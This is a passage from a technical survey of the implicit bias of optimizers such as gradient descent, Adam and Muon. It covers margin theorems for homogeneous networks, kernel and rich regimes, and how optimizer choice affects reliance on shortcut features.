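A previously trained model can supply such large starting weights. Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization*, prove that training from a start of large size R follows a path of straight segments. Training first corrects the misclassified examples and then increases the smallest score. One of their illustrations uses the pair (2, 0) and (1, 2) from above and starts at (−1, −0.2) times R, where the model gets both wrong. In units of R, the weights move to (−0.4, 0.2), where the second example reaches the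 boundary, then to (0, 0.2), where the first example reaches it, and then to (0.4, 0.2), where the two scores are equal. They follow the max-margin direction (2, 1) only after that point. Along such a path, the loss on other data can rise to a peak proportional to R, even if it is close to zero at both ends.

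## How much of this survives in deep networks?

In a broad class of deep classifiers, as in linear ones, gradient descent turns the weights towards a direction that separates the classes widely. In a deep network, however, that direction involves the weights of every layer, and which functions this favours depends on the architecture. No comparable general result exists for deep networks trained on the squared error, and for one very simple network theorists have proved that no result of the usual form is possible.

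### Linear networks

In a linear network, every layer computes only weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Stacking layers adds no new functions, because the output is still w·x for some vector w of effective weights. But gradient descent adjusts the layers' weights rather than w itself, and this changes which w it reaches. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) analyzes this effect for the exponential loss on separable data, assuming that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction.

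The simplest case is a diagonal network of depth k. Each feature passes through its own chain of k weights, and the effective weight wᵢ is their product. A chain of three weights can produce wᵢ = 8 as 2 × 2 × 2, with squared length 12, or as 8 × 1 × 1, with squared length 66. The shortest chain always has weights of equal size, |wᵢ|^(1/k), and its squared length is k|wᵢ|^(2/k). The shortest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 therefore minimize

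Σᵢ |wᵢ|^(2/k).

At depth 1 this is the squared length of w, and at depth 2 it is the sum of the absolute weights, or ℓ1 norm. At greater depths, raising the sum to the power k/2 gives the 2/k quasi-norm, which is not a norm because it violates the triangle inequality. Spreading weight over many features gives a larger sum in deeper networks. Splitting a weight of 1 equally among four features lowers the sum from 1 to 0.25 at depth 1, leaves it at 1 at depth 2, and raises it to 2 at depth 4. Diagonal networks with two or more layers thus favour sparse predictors, which use few features.

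In a fully connected linear network with k layers, the shortest weights that produce w have squared length k‖w‖^(2/k). This grows with the Euclidean length of w at any depth, so training still selects the Euclidean max-margin predictor, as in the linear model. In a linear convolutional network, each convolution is a multiplication at each frequency. The network therefore acts as a diagonal network on the Fourier coefficients of w, and training favours predictors that use few frequencies. Gunasekar and colleagues proved this for filters as wide as the input, and note that the narrower filters used in practice can lead to a different bias.

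A preference for sparsity can increase reliance on a shortcut, as in the earlier example with an intended feature of 1 and a shortcut of 3. Among weights with w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, a diagonal network of depth 2 favours the smallest |w₁| + |w₂|. That sum is 1 for (1, 0), 0.4 for the linear model's solution (0.1, 0.3), and 0.33 for (0, ⅓). The shortcut therefore supplies the whole prediction, compared with 90 percent in the linear model.

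The difference is greater when the features are nearly the same size. With a shortcut of size 1.1, the linear model takes 55 percent of its prediction from the shortcut, and the sparse solution takes all of it. With a shortcut of size 0.9, the linear model takes 45 percent and the sparse solution none. A small difference in scale can thus determine whether the sparse solution relies entirely on the shortcut or ignores it.

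### Kernel and rich regimes

Training may stop long before it reaches the sparse solution. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) studied a depth-2 regression model with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², where every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α. The effective weights wᵢ start at zero for any α, but α still affects their final values.

This is because the gradient on uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ. If α is large, a small relative change in the weights fits the data, so the way the gradients depend on the errors hardly changes and the model learns almost like linear regression. If α is small, the weights must grow many times over. They grow exponentially, and weights on larger features grow faster, so they get far ahead of the others.

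Theorists call the first case the kernel regime. A network in this regime stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights, so it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In the rich regime, the features change during training. Zhao warns that theorems about the kernel regime may explain why very wide networks converge but not how they learn features.

Woodworth and colleagues found the exact preference for every α. If training reaches zero loss, it reaches the exact fit that minimizes

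Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α leads to the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and as α approaches zero the solution approaches the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. With a single training example x, the formula gives wᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ), where ν is set so that the fit is exact. In the example with a shortcut of size 3 and a target of 1, the shortcut supplies 90.0 percent of the prediction for α = 1, 97.1 percent for α = 0.1 and 99.85 percent for α = 0.01.

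When the features are close in size, α must be much smaller. With a shortcut of size 1.1, α must be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ before the shortcut supplies 99 percent of the prediction. Woodworth and colleagues prove that at depth 2 an exponentially small α is always enough to approximate the ℓ1 solution, and that some problems require α to be that small. From depth 3 on, a polynomially small α is enough. For the squared loss, the limit is the ℓ1 solution at every depth from 2 up, whereas for the logistic loss the quasi-norm changes with depth.

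In linear regression, training reaches the exact fit closest to its starting point, but this rule already fails in this model. Woodworth and colleagues computed which w has the layer weights closest to their starting values, and it generally differs from the w that minimizes Q. The two agree only in the limits of very small and very large α.

If only r of d features affect the label, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to predict well, while the minimum-norm solution needs on the order of d. Starting very close to zero favors the ℓ1 solution but slows training, because all the gradients vanish when the weights are zero. In experiments with nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard starting scales lie near the edge of the kernel regime. In their analysis of wide linear models, adding units can have the same effect as starting with larger weights.

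In classification the weights never stop growing, so the network eventually leaves the kernel regime from any finite start. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) proves that diagonal networks of depth k with large α leave it when log(1/loss) is about as large as α^k. The table shows the depth-2 model with the exponential loss on the example with a shortcut of size 3.

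| Starting scale α | Shortcut's share of the score at loss 0.01 | Share at loss 10⁻¹⁰ | Loss needed for a 99 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | about 10⁻²³⁸⁰⁰ |
| 1 | 90.5% | 93.8% | about 10⁻²³⁸ |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.004 |

Moroshko and colleagues report similar figures from simulations with three training examples. Starting from an initialization scale of α = 1, their network came close to the ℓ1 solution only at a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Starting from α = 100, it needed a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ to move away from the kernel solution. At realistic scales and losses, the solution was often far from both limits. A correct theorem about infinite training can therefore give the wrong prediction for a network whose training stops at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰.

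### The margin theorem for homogeneous networks

Most practical networks are nonlinear. A ReLU network, for example, replaces each hidden unit's value z with max(0, z). If the network has k layers and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^k. A network is called homogeneous if scaling its weights by c always multiplies its output by the same fixed power of c. Convolutional and max-pooling layers preserve this property.

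The central theorem about these networks combines two papers, Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*. Let θ be the vector of all the network's weights and f(θ; x) its output. Suppose that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, trains the network on the logistic loss. Suppose also that at some moment the loss, summed over the examples, falls below log 2, which guarantees that the network classifies every training example correctly. Then:

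1. The loss goes to zero and the length of θ goes to infinity.
2. The direction θ/‖θ‖ converges.
3. The limit is the direction of a KKT point of the problem: minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Lyu and Li proved the first statement, and proved the third for any direction that training keeps returning to. Ji and Telgarsky proved that there is only one such direction. Their proof requires a technical condition that rules out functions on which the weights would circle forever, and standard layers satisfy it. For gradient descent with finite steps, Lyu and Li's proof requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU networks.

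Their proof follows a smoothed version of the margin. For the exponential loss it is

log(1/L(θ)) / ‖θ‖^k,

which approaches the smallest score divided by ‖θ‖^k as the weights grow. Lyu and Li split the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens θ and a part that turns it. Once the loss is low enough, lengthening never reduces the smoothed margin, and turning increases it. Since the margin has an upper limit, the weights can't go on turning at a steady rate as they grow. When they have nearly stopped turning, the gradient points along θ, and the examples with the lowest scores dominate it. As in the linear case, these are the KKT conditions.

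Lyu and Li also relate the limit to the support vector machine. If the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at the limiting direction, then that direction is the max-margin solution for those features. The linear theorem therefore holds for the features the network ends up with, but it does not determine which features those are, which is the more important question for shortcuts.

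The margin can grow very slowly. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data, and its normalized margin reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, by which time the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Still, ordinary training seems to get close enough to a KKT point for the theorem to matter in practice. Vardi describes work that used the KKT conditions to reconstruct training examples from the weights of trained networks.

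### Why a KKT point may be far from the widest margin

In the linear problem, only the optimum satisfies the KKT conditions. In a deep network, the constraints are not convex, and points with much smaller margins can also satisfy the KKT conditions.

A diagonal network of depth 3 shows this. Its effective weights are u₁³ and u₂³, so the shortcut example has the score u₁³ + 3u₂³. The weights (1, 0), which use only the intended feature, and (0, 0.69), which use only the shortcut, both give a score of 1. Both are KKT points, but the second vector is shorter, and at equal length it has three times the margin. Yet (1, 0) is a local optimum, because any small turn away from it reduces the margin.

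Gradient flow has an exact solution for this network. From positive starting weights, training ends at the intended feature alone if u₁ starts at more than three times u₂, and at the shortcut alone if it starts at less than that. In a linear classifier, the influence of the starting weights eventually vanishes. In this network it persists, so training can end at the intended feature even though the shortcut has the wider margin.

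A KKT point need not be a local optimum. At depth 2 the score is u₁² + 3u₂², and (1, 0) still satisfies the KKT conditions, but any small weight on the shortcut increases the margin. Gradient flow stays at such a point only if the shortcut's weight starts at exactly zero. ReLU networks can converge to a KKT point that is not a local optimum even from random starting weights. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) constructed a dataset on which this happens to a fully connected ReLU network with positive probability. In their construction, one neuron's contribution grows without limit while another's stays constant, so the second neuron's relative contribution tends to zero.

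The table gives their guarantees for networks of depth 2. "None" means that the KKT point may fail to be even a local optimum.

| Network | Linear units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Global optimum | None |
| Some connections missing, no shared weights | None | None |
| No shared weights, no hidden neuron with all-zero weights | Global optimum | None |
| No shared weights, every hidden neuron receives a nonzero input on every example | Global optimum | Local optimum |
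| Shared weights allowed, as in convolutional networks, with the same condition on inputs | None | None |

Fully connected linear networks reach a global optimum of the max-margin problem at any depth. For other deep networks, Vardi and colleagues obtain positive results mainly for a weaker property, in which each layer maximizes the margin with the other layers held fixed.

### Short weights and simple functions

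Even at a global optimum, weights with a small norm do not guarantee a function that people would consider simple. In a linear convolutional network of depth 2 whose input is a sequence of 784 numbers, a predictor that reads just one number uses all 784 frequencies equally, even though it seems simple. A predictor with the same Euclidean norm that adds up all the numbers with equal weights uses only one frequency. The sum of the Fourier coefficients' absolute values is 28 times larger for the first predictor, so the network is biased towards the second. A diagonal network of the same depth has the opposite bias, by the same factor.

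Other architectures have their own measures of simplicity. Woodworth and colleagues cite a result that, in infinitely wide ReLU networks with a single input variable, a vanishing penalty on the weights favours functions with little total bending, which is closer to the everyday meaning of "simple". But this preference does not distinguish the intended feature from a shortcut if the label varies just as smoothly with both.

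Translating results about weights into results about functions is also less reliable at KKT points. Gunasekar and colleagues note that a stationary point of the problem in the layers' weights may not be special as a predictor. They therefore had to prove their results for diagonal and convolutional networks directly in terms of w. Even when training finds a wide margin, Vardi notes that it is unclear whether the known margin-based guarantees for nonlinear networks are tight enough to explain accuracy with realistic amounts of data.

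### Regression: low rank without a small norm

Much of the research on the squared loss has used matrix factorization as a simple substitute for a deep network. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a partly known matrix. The model is a product W = W₂W₁ of two square matrices, or of more than two in deep matrix factorization, and gradient flow fits the product to the known entries. Since the factors are full-sized, W can be any matrix, so the loss can be zero whatever values the unknown entries take.

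In practice, training from a small start tends to find matrices of low rank, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that training from an infinitesimally small start minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute. Arora and colleagues examined the conjecture for deeper factorizations in 2019, in a line of work that Vardi describes as finding evidence on both sides. A later paper refuted the conjecture.

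Razin and Cohen found in 2020 that a norm may be the wrong kind of explanation. They showed that gradient flow can approach zero loss while the matrix grows without limit, even though exact fits of finite size exist. A two-by-two example shows how a matrix can grow while getting closer to rank 1. Suppose the off-diagonal entries must be 1, one diagonal entry must be 0, and the other, a, is unknown. When a = 0, both singular values are 1 and every common norm is at its smallest. When a = 10, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is much larger but much closer to rank 1. As a goes to infinity, so do the norms, while the second singular value goes to zero. Training that favours low rank would therefore keep increasing a instead of settling at a = 0, where the norms are smallest.

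Razin and Cohen therefore proposed rank as the better explanation. Vardi reports later theoretical and experimental evidence that gradient flow from an infinitesimal start is equivalent to Greedy Low-Rank Learning, a procedure that searches for a low-rank fit. The starting scale matters here, as it does for sparsity. In experiments by Woodworth and colleagues, training from a small start recovered a low-rank matrix from part of its entries. In the kernel regime, training instead minimizes the sum of the squared entries, and recovering a d-by-d matrix takes on the order of d² known entries, a constant fraction of the total.

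Even a single ReLU neuron, one of the simplest nonlinear networks, has no exact penalty that determines which zero-loss solution training selects. Suppose a neuron with output max(0, w·x), trained on the squared loss from w = 0, always reached the exact fit with the smallest value of some function R(w), such as a norm. Vardi and Shamir proved in 2021 that R would need to have the same value at every nonzero w, so it could not distinguish between exact fits. With a strictly increasing activation function in place of ReLU, a single neuron does reach the exact fit closest to its initial weights.

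A ReLU neuron still has an implicit bias despite the impossibility result. If gradient flow from zero reaches an exact fit, the weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data exactly. The norm therefore describes the preference approximately, but it can't be used to predict which of two exact fits of similar length training will select. In two-layer ReLU networks, gradient flow reaches the exact fit with the shortest weights if the training inputs are all perpendicular to each other and the starting weights meet certain conditions. The tendency towards low rank is not general either. Another result that Vardi reviews shows that two-layer ReLU networks trained on small datasets with the squared loss do not minimize the rank of their weight matrices.

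### Skip connections and attention

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies different parts of the sum by different powers of c, so the network is no longer homogeneous. Bias terms cause the same problem. In experiments, the loss of homogeneity seems to matter less than one would expect from the proofs. Ji and Telgarsky trained a DenseNet, an image network with many skip connections and bias terms, and its margins on the CIFAR images still converged. The normalized margin of Lyu and Li's convolutional network also kept increasing when they included bias terms.

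Cai and colleagues extended the theorem to many such networks in 2025. They require the network to be nearly homogeneous, meaning its departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than its output as the weights grow. Once the loss falls below a threshold that depends on the size of this departure, the weights again converge in direction to a KKT point of a margin problem. The result covers certain networks with skip connections. Like the original theorem, it concerns very late training and doesn't guarantee that the KKT point is an optimum.

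Attention layers, the main component of language models, depart further from homogeneity. An attention layer scores each token (a word or piece of a word) using the product of two learned matrices, the query and key weights, and converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1. Scaling up both matrices by a factor c concentrates the attention on the tokens with the highest scores, rather than multiplying the layer's output by a power of c.

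The results on attention mostly concern a single layer. In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023), Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that, under conditions on the data and initialization, gradient descent on a layer's attention weights converges in direction to a max-margin solution that separates the most useful tokens from the rest. The solution also depends on factorization. With a vanishing penalty on separate query and key matrices, it minimizes the nuclear norm of their product, which favours low rank. Training the product directly as a single matrix gives a solution that minimizes the sum of its squared entries instead. No comparable theorem covers a full language model with many attention layers.

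Language models are also rarely trained with plain gradient descent. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extend the margin theorem to Adam and Muon, two common optimizers that each favour a margin measured in a different norm. Their proof assumes that the direction of the weights converges. It also requires smooth homogeneous networks, which excludes standard ReLU, skip connections and attention.

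## Does changing the optimizer change the solution?

Changing the optimizer can change which zero-loss solution training reaches, even if the data, loss and starting weights stay the same. Soudry and colleagues noted that their max-margin result is specific to gradient descent and that Adam has a different bias. Theorists know how the solution changes for a family of simple optimizers. For Adam and Muon, the solution depends on details such as the learning rate schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training.

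### Measuring the size of a step

Gradient descent moves directly against the gradient because, among all short steps of the same Euclidean length, that one lowers the loss most. If length is measured differently, another step is best. Steepest descent with respect to a norm ‖·‖ takes the step v that minimizes

∇L(w)·v + ½‖v‖².

The first term is the change in loss that the gradient predicts, and the second is a penalty on the size of the step. Measuring that size with the Euclidean norm gives gradient descent. The maximum norm, which is the size of the largest entry, gives sign descent. Once one weight moves, moving the others equally far doesn't increase the maximum norm, so every weight moves by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

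Gunasekar and colleagues showed that, on separable data with the exponential loss, the limiting direction of each of these methods solves the earlier max-margin problem, with ‖w‖ measured in that method's own norm. The table shows the result for the example, now labelled +1, with an intended feature of 1 and a shortcut of 3.

| Optimizer | Norm | Shortest weights with a score of 1 | Shortcut's share of the score | Score with the shortcut flipped |
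|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.90 | −0.8 |
| Sign descent | Maximum | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (0, 0.33) | 1.00 | −1 |

Sign descent gives the two features equal weights, but the shortcut still supplies three quarters of the score because it is three times as large as the other feature. A shortcut of size s supplies s/(1 + s) of the score under sign descent, compared with s²/(1 + s²) under gradient descent. All three optimizers get the flipped example wrong whenever s is greater than 1.

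With more features, the choice of norm can decide whether the prediction is right. Suppose there are four intended features of size 1 and one shortcut of size 3. Under sign descent, the intended features together contribute 4/7 of the score and the shortcut 3/7, so the model is right even when the shortcut flips. Under gradient descent, the shares are 4/13 and 9/13, so the model is wrong when the shortcut flips. If the feature of size 3 were the intended one and the four small features were shortcuts that all flip together, the model trained with gradient descent would be right and the one trained with sign descent would be wrong. Sign descent favours evidence spread over many features, whether or not those features are the intended ones.

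In these other norms, too, the margin is a distance from the decision boundary, measured in a matching norm on the inputs. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) therefore restates the result in terms of robustness. Steepest descent converges to the classifier most robust to a corresponding kind of small input change. For coordinate descent, the size of a change is the largest change to any single feature. By this measure, reversing the prediction in the two-feature example takes a change of at least 3 for coordinate descent's classifier, compared with 2.5 for gradient descent's and 2 for sign descent's. But coordinate descent's classifier relies entirely on the shortcut, and flipping the shortcut changes that feature by 6, well beyond the changes this kind of robustness covers.

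The match between optimizer and norm does not carry over to regression. Gunasekar and colleagues found that, on the squared error, steepest descent in a general norm need not reach the exact fit closest to the starting point in that norm, even with infinitely small steps. The endpoint also depends on the step size. Classification has exceptions too, such as AdaGrad, which shrinks each weight's steps according to the size of that weight's past gradients. Its limit depends on the starting conditions and the step size.

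Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended the classification result to homogeneous networks, where steepest descent leads to KKT points of the max-margin problem in the optimizer's norm.

### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a correction for the short history, m is the gradient and v is its square. Apart from ε, their ratio is therefore +1 or −1, and Adam does exactly what sign descent does. As long as the gradients change slowly compared with the running averages, the two remain similar. Many researchers have therefore used sign descent as a simple substitute for Adam.

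Gronich and Vardi (2026) show in *Watch Your Step* that this substitution can give the wrong bias. They study a continuous-time version of Adam with ε = 0 and a learning rate proportional to t^α, so α = 0 is a constant rate and a more negative α means faster decay. For a homogeneous network of degree L (the depth, for linear and ReLU networks without bias terms), they find three ranges of α.

| Depth L | Maximum-norm bias | Maximum-norm bias under an extra condition | No fixed norm |
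|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α < 0 | 0 to 0.5 | α > 0.5 |
| 2 | α < −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | α > 0 |
| 3 | α < −0.67 | −0.67 to −0.17 | α > −0.17 |
| 10 | α < −0.9 | −0.9 to −0.4 | α > −0.4 |

The results with strong decay require a smooth network. The extra condition is that the gradient's direction converges to a vector with no zero entries. With a constant learning rate, any network deeper than two layers falls in the last column.

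The reason is a race between the gradients and the running average v. In the last column, the squared gradients shrink slightly faster than v does, so the large gradients from early in training continue to dominate v. Since v shrinks at the same rate for every weight, its relative sizes across the weights stop changing. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step size for each weight, smaller for weights whose early gradients were large. It reaches KKT points of a margin problem with the penalty

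Σⱼ √ωⱼ θⱼ²,

where ωⱼ is the limit of v for weight j after dividing out the common decay.

The starting weights affect the early gradients, which affect the values ωⱼ and therefore the limit. Gronich and Vardi prove this with a linear network that has one unit per layer and is trained on two examples. By changing only the starting weights, they can make training converge to any direction in a continuous region. A fixed penalty that explained all these limits would have to be constant, so it could not explain why training converged to one rather than another. For wider linear networks, they rule out every nonconstant convex penalty, including every squared norm.

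The two-feature example shows how much this weighting can matter, although the theorem concerns deeper networks. If the penalty is a·w₁² + b·w₂², the shortcut's share of the score is 9a/(9a + b). If the early gradients are proportional to the features, then b = 3a and the share is 0.75, as in sign descent. If other examples made the shortcut's early gradients ten times the intended feature's, the share would be 0.47, and the model would be right when the shortcut flips. If the intended feature's early gradients were three times the shortcut's, the share would be 0.96. A large early gradient on a feature thus reduces the model's later reliance on it.

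A positive ε changes the limit again, because as the gradients vanish, √v eventually becomes much smaller than ε and Adam turns into gradient descent with step size η/ε. Earlier theorems that kept ε fixed therefore gave a Euclidean bias.

AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. This keeps the weights finite, so the limit is no longer a max-margin direction. Gronich and Vardi cite a result by Xie and Li (2024) that the limit points satisfy the KKT conditions for minimizing the loss with a bound on the largest weight. The decay is explicit, but the bound is on the largest weight because of the size of Adam's steps. If each step moves a weight by η in the same direction while decay removes ηλ times its value, the weight stops growing at 1/λ.

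### Muon

Muon works on whole weight matrices, and developers have adopted it for language models such as DeepSeek-V4 (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, *To Use or not to Use Muon*, 2026). Any gradient matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains their strengths, the singular values. An idealized version of Muon sets every nonzero singular value to 1 and takes a step along −UVᵀ. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value, so idealized Muon favours a wide margin relative to that norm. For networks with several layers, Gronich and Vardi showed in their earlier paper that the relevant norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer, if the learning rate decays strongly enough.

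Computing U and V exactly at every step is expensive, so the practical version approximates UVᵀ. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) plus a small stabilizer ε, by default 10⁻⁷. It then applies the polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to the singular values five times, which moves most of them close to 1.

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that in linear classification, with a suitably small constant step size, this version loses the spectral bias and converges to the same direction as gradient descent. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, dividing by its norm plus ε is nearly the same as dividing by ε. The singular values of the result are so small that only the first term of the polynomial matters, and five rounds multiply each of them by 3.4445⁵, or about 485. The step is therefore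 almost exactly a multiple of the gradient. The remaining differences add up to a finite amount, so they do not affect the final direction of the weights, which grow without limit.

The simplest example has a single input matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the score is 2W₁₁ + W₂₂. Training starts from zero.

| Method | Limit of W₁₁/W₂₂ | Larger entry's share of the score |
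|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 | 80% |
| Muon with exact UVᵀ | 1 | 67% |
| Muon with five iterations, ε = 0 | about 0.62 | 55% |
| Muon with five iterations, fixed ε > 0 | 2 | 80% |

Without the stabilizer, the approximation gives more weight to the smaller entry, which neither max-margin solution does. In simulations of 500,000 steps with a positive ε, the ratio moved towards 2, earlier for larger ε. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu also prove that a different polynomial preserves the spectral bias if the number of iterations grows during training. Under their formula, step one million uses 69 iterations instead of five. Their results cover linear models trained on all the data at once and leave the question open for nonlinear networks.

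### How soon the limits apply

With its default settings, Muon begins to return to gradient descent only when the gradient's norm is around 10⁻¹⁰, a threshold calculated from the polynomial. Large language models do not fit their training text perfectly, so their gradients do not become that small. For these models, the spectral analysis of each step is probably a better guide than the final direction in Wu, Mansouri and Zhu's theorem.

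The experiments on Adam suggest something similar. Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks to separate even from odd digits in 1,024 MNIST images, with learning-rate schedules from α = −0.7 to a constant rate. They used standard starting weights and stopped when the loss reached 10⁻¹⁰ or after a million steps. For most of training, ε = 10⁻⁸ gave margins similar to those with ε = 0. Late in training, the maximum-norm margin fell and the Euclidean margin rose in the runs with faster decay, as the fixed-ε theorems predict. But at the end, the maximum-norm margins were still ordered by schedule, with the largest under strong decay. The results for ε = 0 therefore described these runs better than the eventual limit for fixed ε did.

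Other experiments support the link between optimizer and norm. In their earlier paper, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks on 2,048 digits to a loss of 10⁻⁸, with a strongly decaying learning rate. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest maximum-norm margins. The weights' direction barely changed in the second half of training. This held for ReLU networks too, although the theorem does not cover them.

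Even if we predict the norm accurately, we may not be able to tell which features a deep network will use. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) study data that a network can separate with either a straight boundary or a bent one that uses more features. In a separable version of their problem, both boundaries are KKT points for the Euclidean norm and for the maximum norm. The margin theorems therefore allow both gradient descent and Adam to reach either boundary, so Vasudeva and colleagues had to analyse the path of training to explain why the two optimizers differ.

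### Large steps and noisy gradients

The step size can also affect which exact fit training selects. As in linear regression, gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the curvature of the loss there is below 2/η in every direction, where η is the step size. Larger steps therefore keep training from settling at sharp minima, where the curvature is high. This does not affect the choice in linear regression, where every exact fit has the same curvature, but it can in a nonlinear model, where the curvature can vary between fits.

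A diagonal network of depth 2 shows how step size can change the solution. Its output on the two-feature example is u₁² + 3u₂², the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. At an exact fit, the largest curvature is 4u₁² + 36u₂², which is 4 if the network uses only the intended feature and 12 if it uses only the shortcut. With a step size of 0.3, training can settle only where the curvature is below 6.7, so the shortcut must supply less than a third of the output. With very small steps from a tiny start, the same network relies almost entirely on the shortcut. The flattest fit here uses only the smaller, intended feature, even though using the larger shortcut feature would give a shorter weight vector. This calculation does not show that training with the larger step size will reach a fit where it can settle.

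Noise from small batches makes the condition stricter. A step based on a single example depends on the curvature of that example's loss, which may be much higher than the average. The noise disappears at an exact fit, where every example's gradient is zero, but it grows quickly with distance from a sharp minimum.

Whether flatness helps models avoid shortcuts is less clear. Vasudeva and colleagues cite work in which SGD reached flatter minima than Adam. They also cite evidence that flatness can correlate with higher accuracy on data like the training data, but that when the data change, it can fail to predict accuracy or even correlate with lower accuracy.

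### Comparing optimizers on shortcuts

Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on six datasets with shortcuts that usually agreed with the label. The table below gives test accuracy in percent, with the spread across runs. For the first five datasets, they divided the test examples into groups by label and shortcut, and the table shows accuracy on the worst group. For the last, it shows overall accuracy.

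| Dataset | Intended feature | Shortcut | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of a demographic group | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |
| Dominoes | Car or truck | Handwritten digit | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 3.2 |
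| Boolean features | Function of eight bits | One other bit | 89.6 ± 1.9 | 97.9 ± 0.7 |

Adam scored higher on every dataset, but the evidence is uneven. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences are within the spread. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy across the groups was also almost 11 points lower, so SGD may simply have trained badly. The MultiNLI result is more convincing because the averages differed by less than 2 points while worst-group accuracy differed by 13. Tuning also differed on Waterbirds and CelebA, where Vasudeva and colleagues tried several settings for Adam but took SGD's from earlier work.

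In Dominoes, each picture has a digit above a photo of a vehicle, and the digit agrees with the label in 95 percent of the training pictures. Adam's 14 percent on the worst group means the network still relied heavily on the digit. When the agreement was 99 percent, worst-group accuracy was close to zero for both optimizers. Yet the networks had learned something about the vehicles, because when Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy in the 95 percent version rose to 71 percent for SGD and 85 percent for Adam.

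Vasudeva and colleagues also tested a shortcut that held for every training image, with a red patch on 0s and a green patch on 1s and 2s. When the colours were swapped at test time, a two-layer network trained with SGD scored 66.6 percent and one trained with Adam scored 86 percent. The SGD network's predictions matched a linear model's on 95.5 percent of the test images, and the Adam network's matched on 84 percent. They attribute the difference to SGD's bias toward simple features, but add that this bias can be useful on other tasks.

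Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether the choice of optimizer affects which features a network uses. They added a pixel to every MNIST image at a position that identified the digit, then trained a small convolutional network with SGD, Adam or Muon. Either the digit's shape or the pixel was enough for a perfect fit. To see which one a network used, they removed the pixel from some test images and moved it to another digit's position in others.

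With the pixel at its default intensity, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel than either Adam or Muon. When the shape and the pixel indicated different labels, the final SGD network's predictions matched the shape more often, and the Muon network's matched the pixel more often. As the pixel became brighter, the ranking of SGD and Muon reversed. Both results also appeared when 5 or 10 percent of the training images lacked the pixel. Peak accuracy somewhat overstates how well all the optimizers would do in practice, because finding the peak requires test images without the pixel, which designers may not have.

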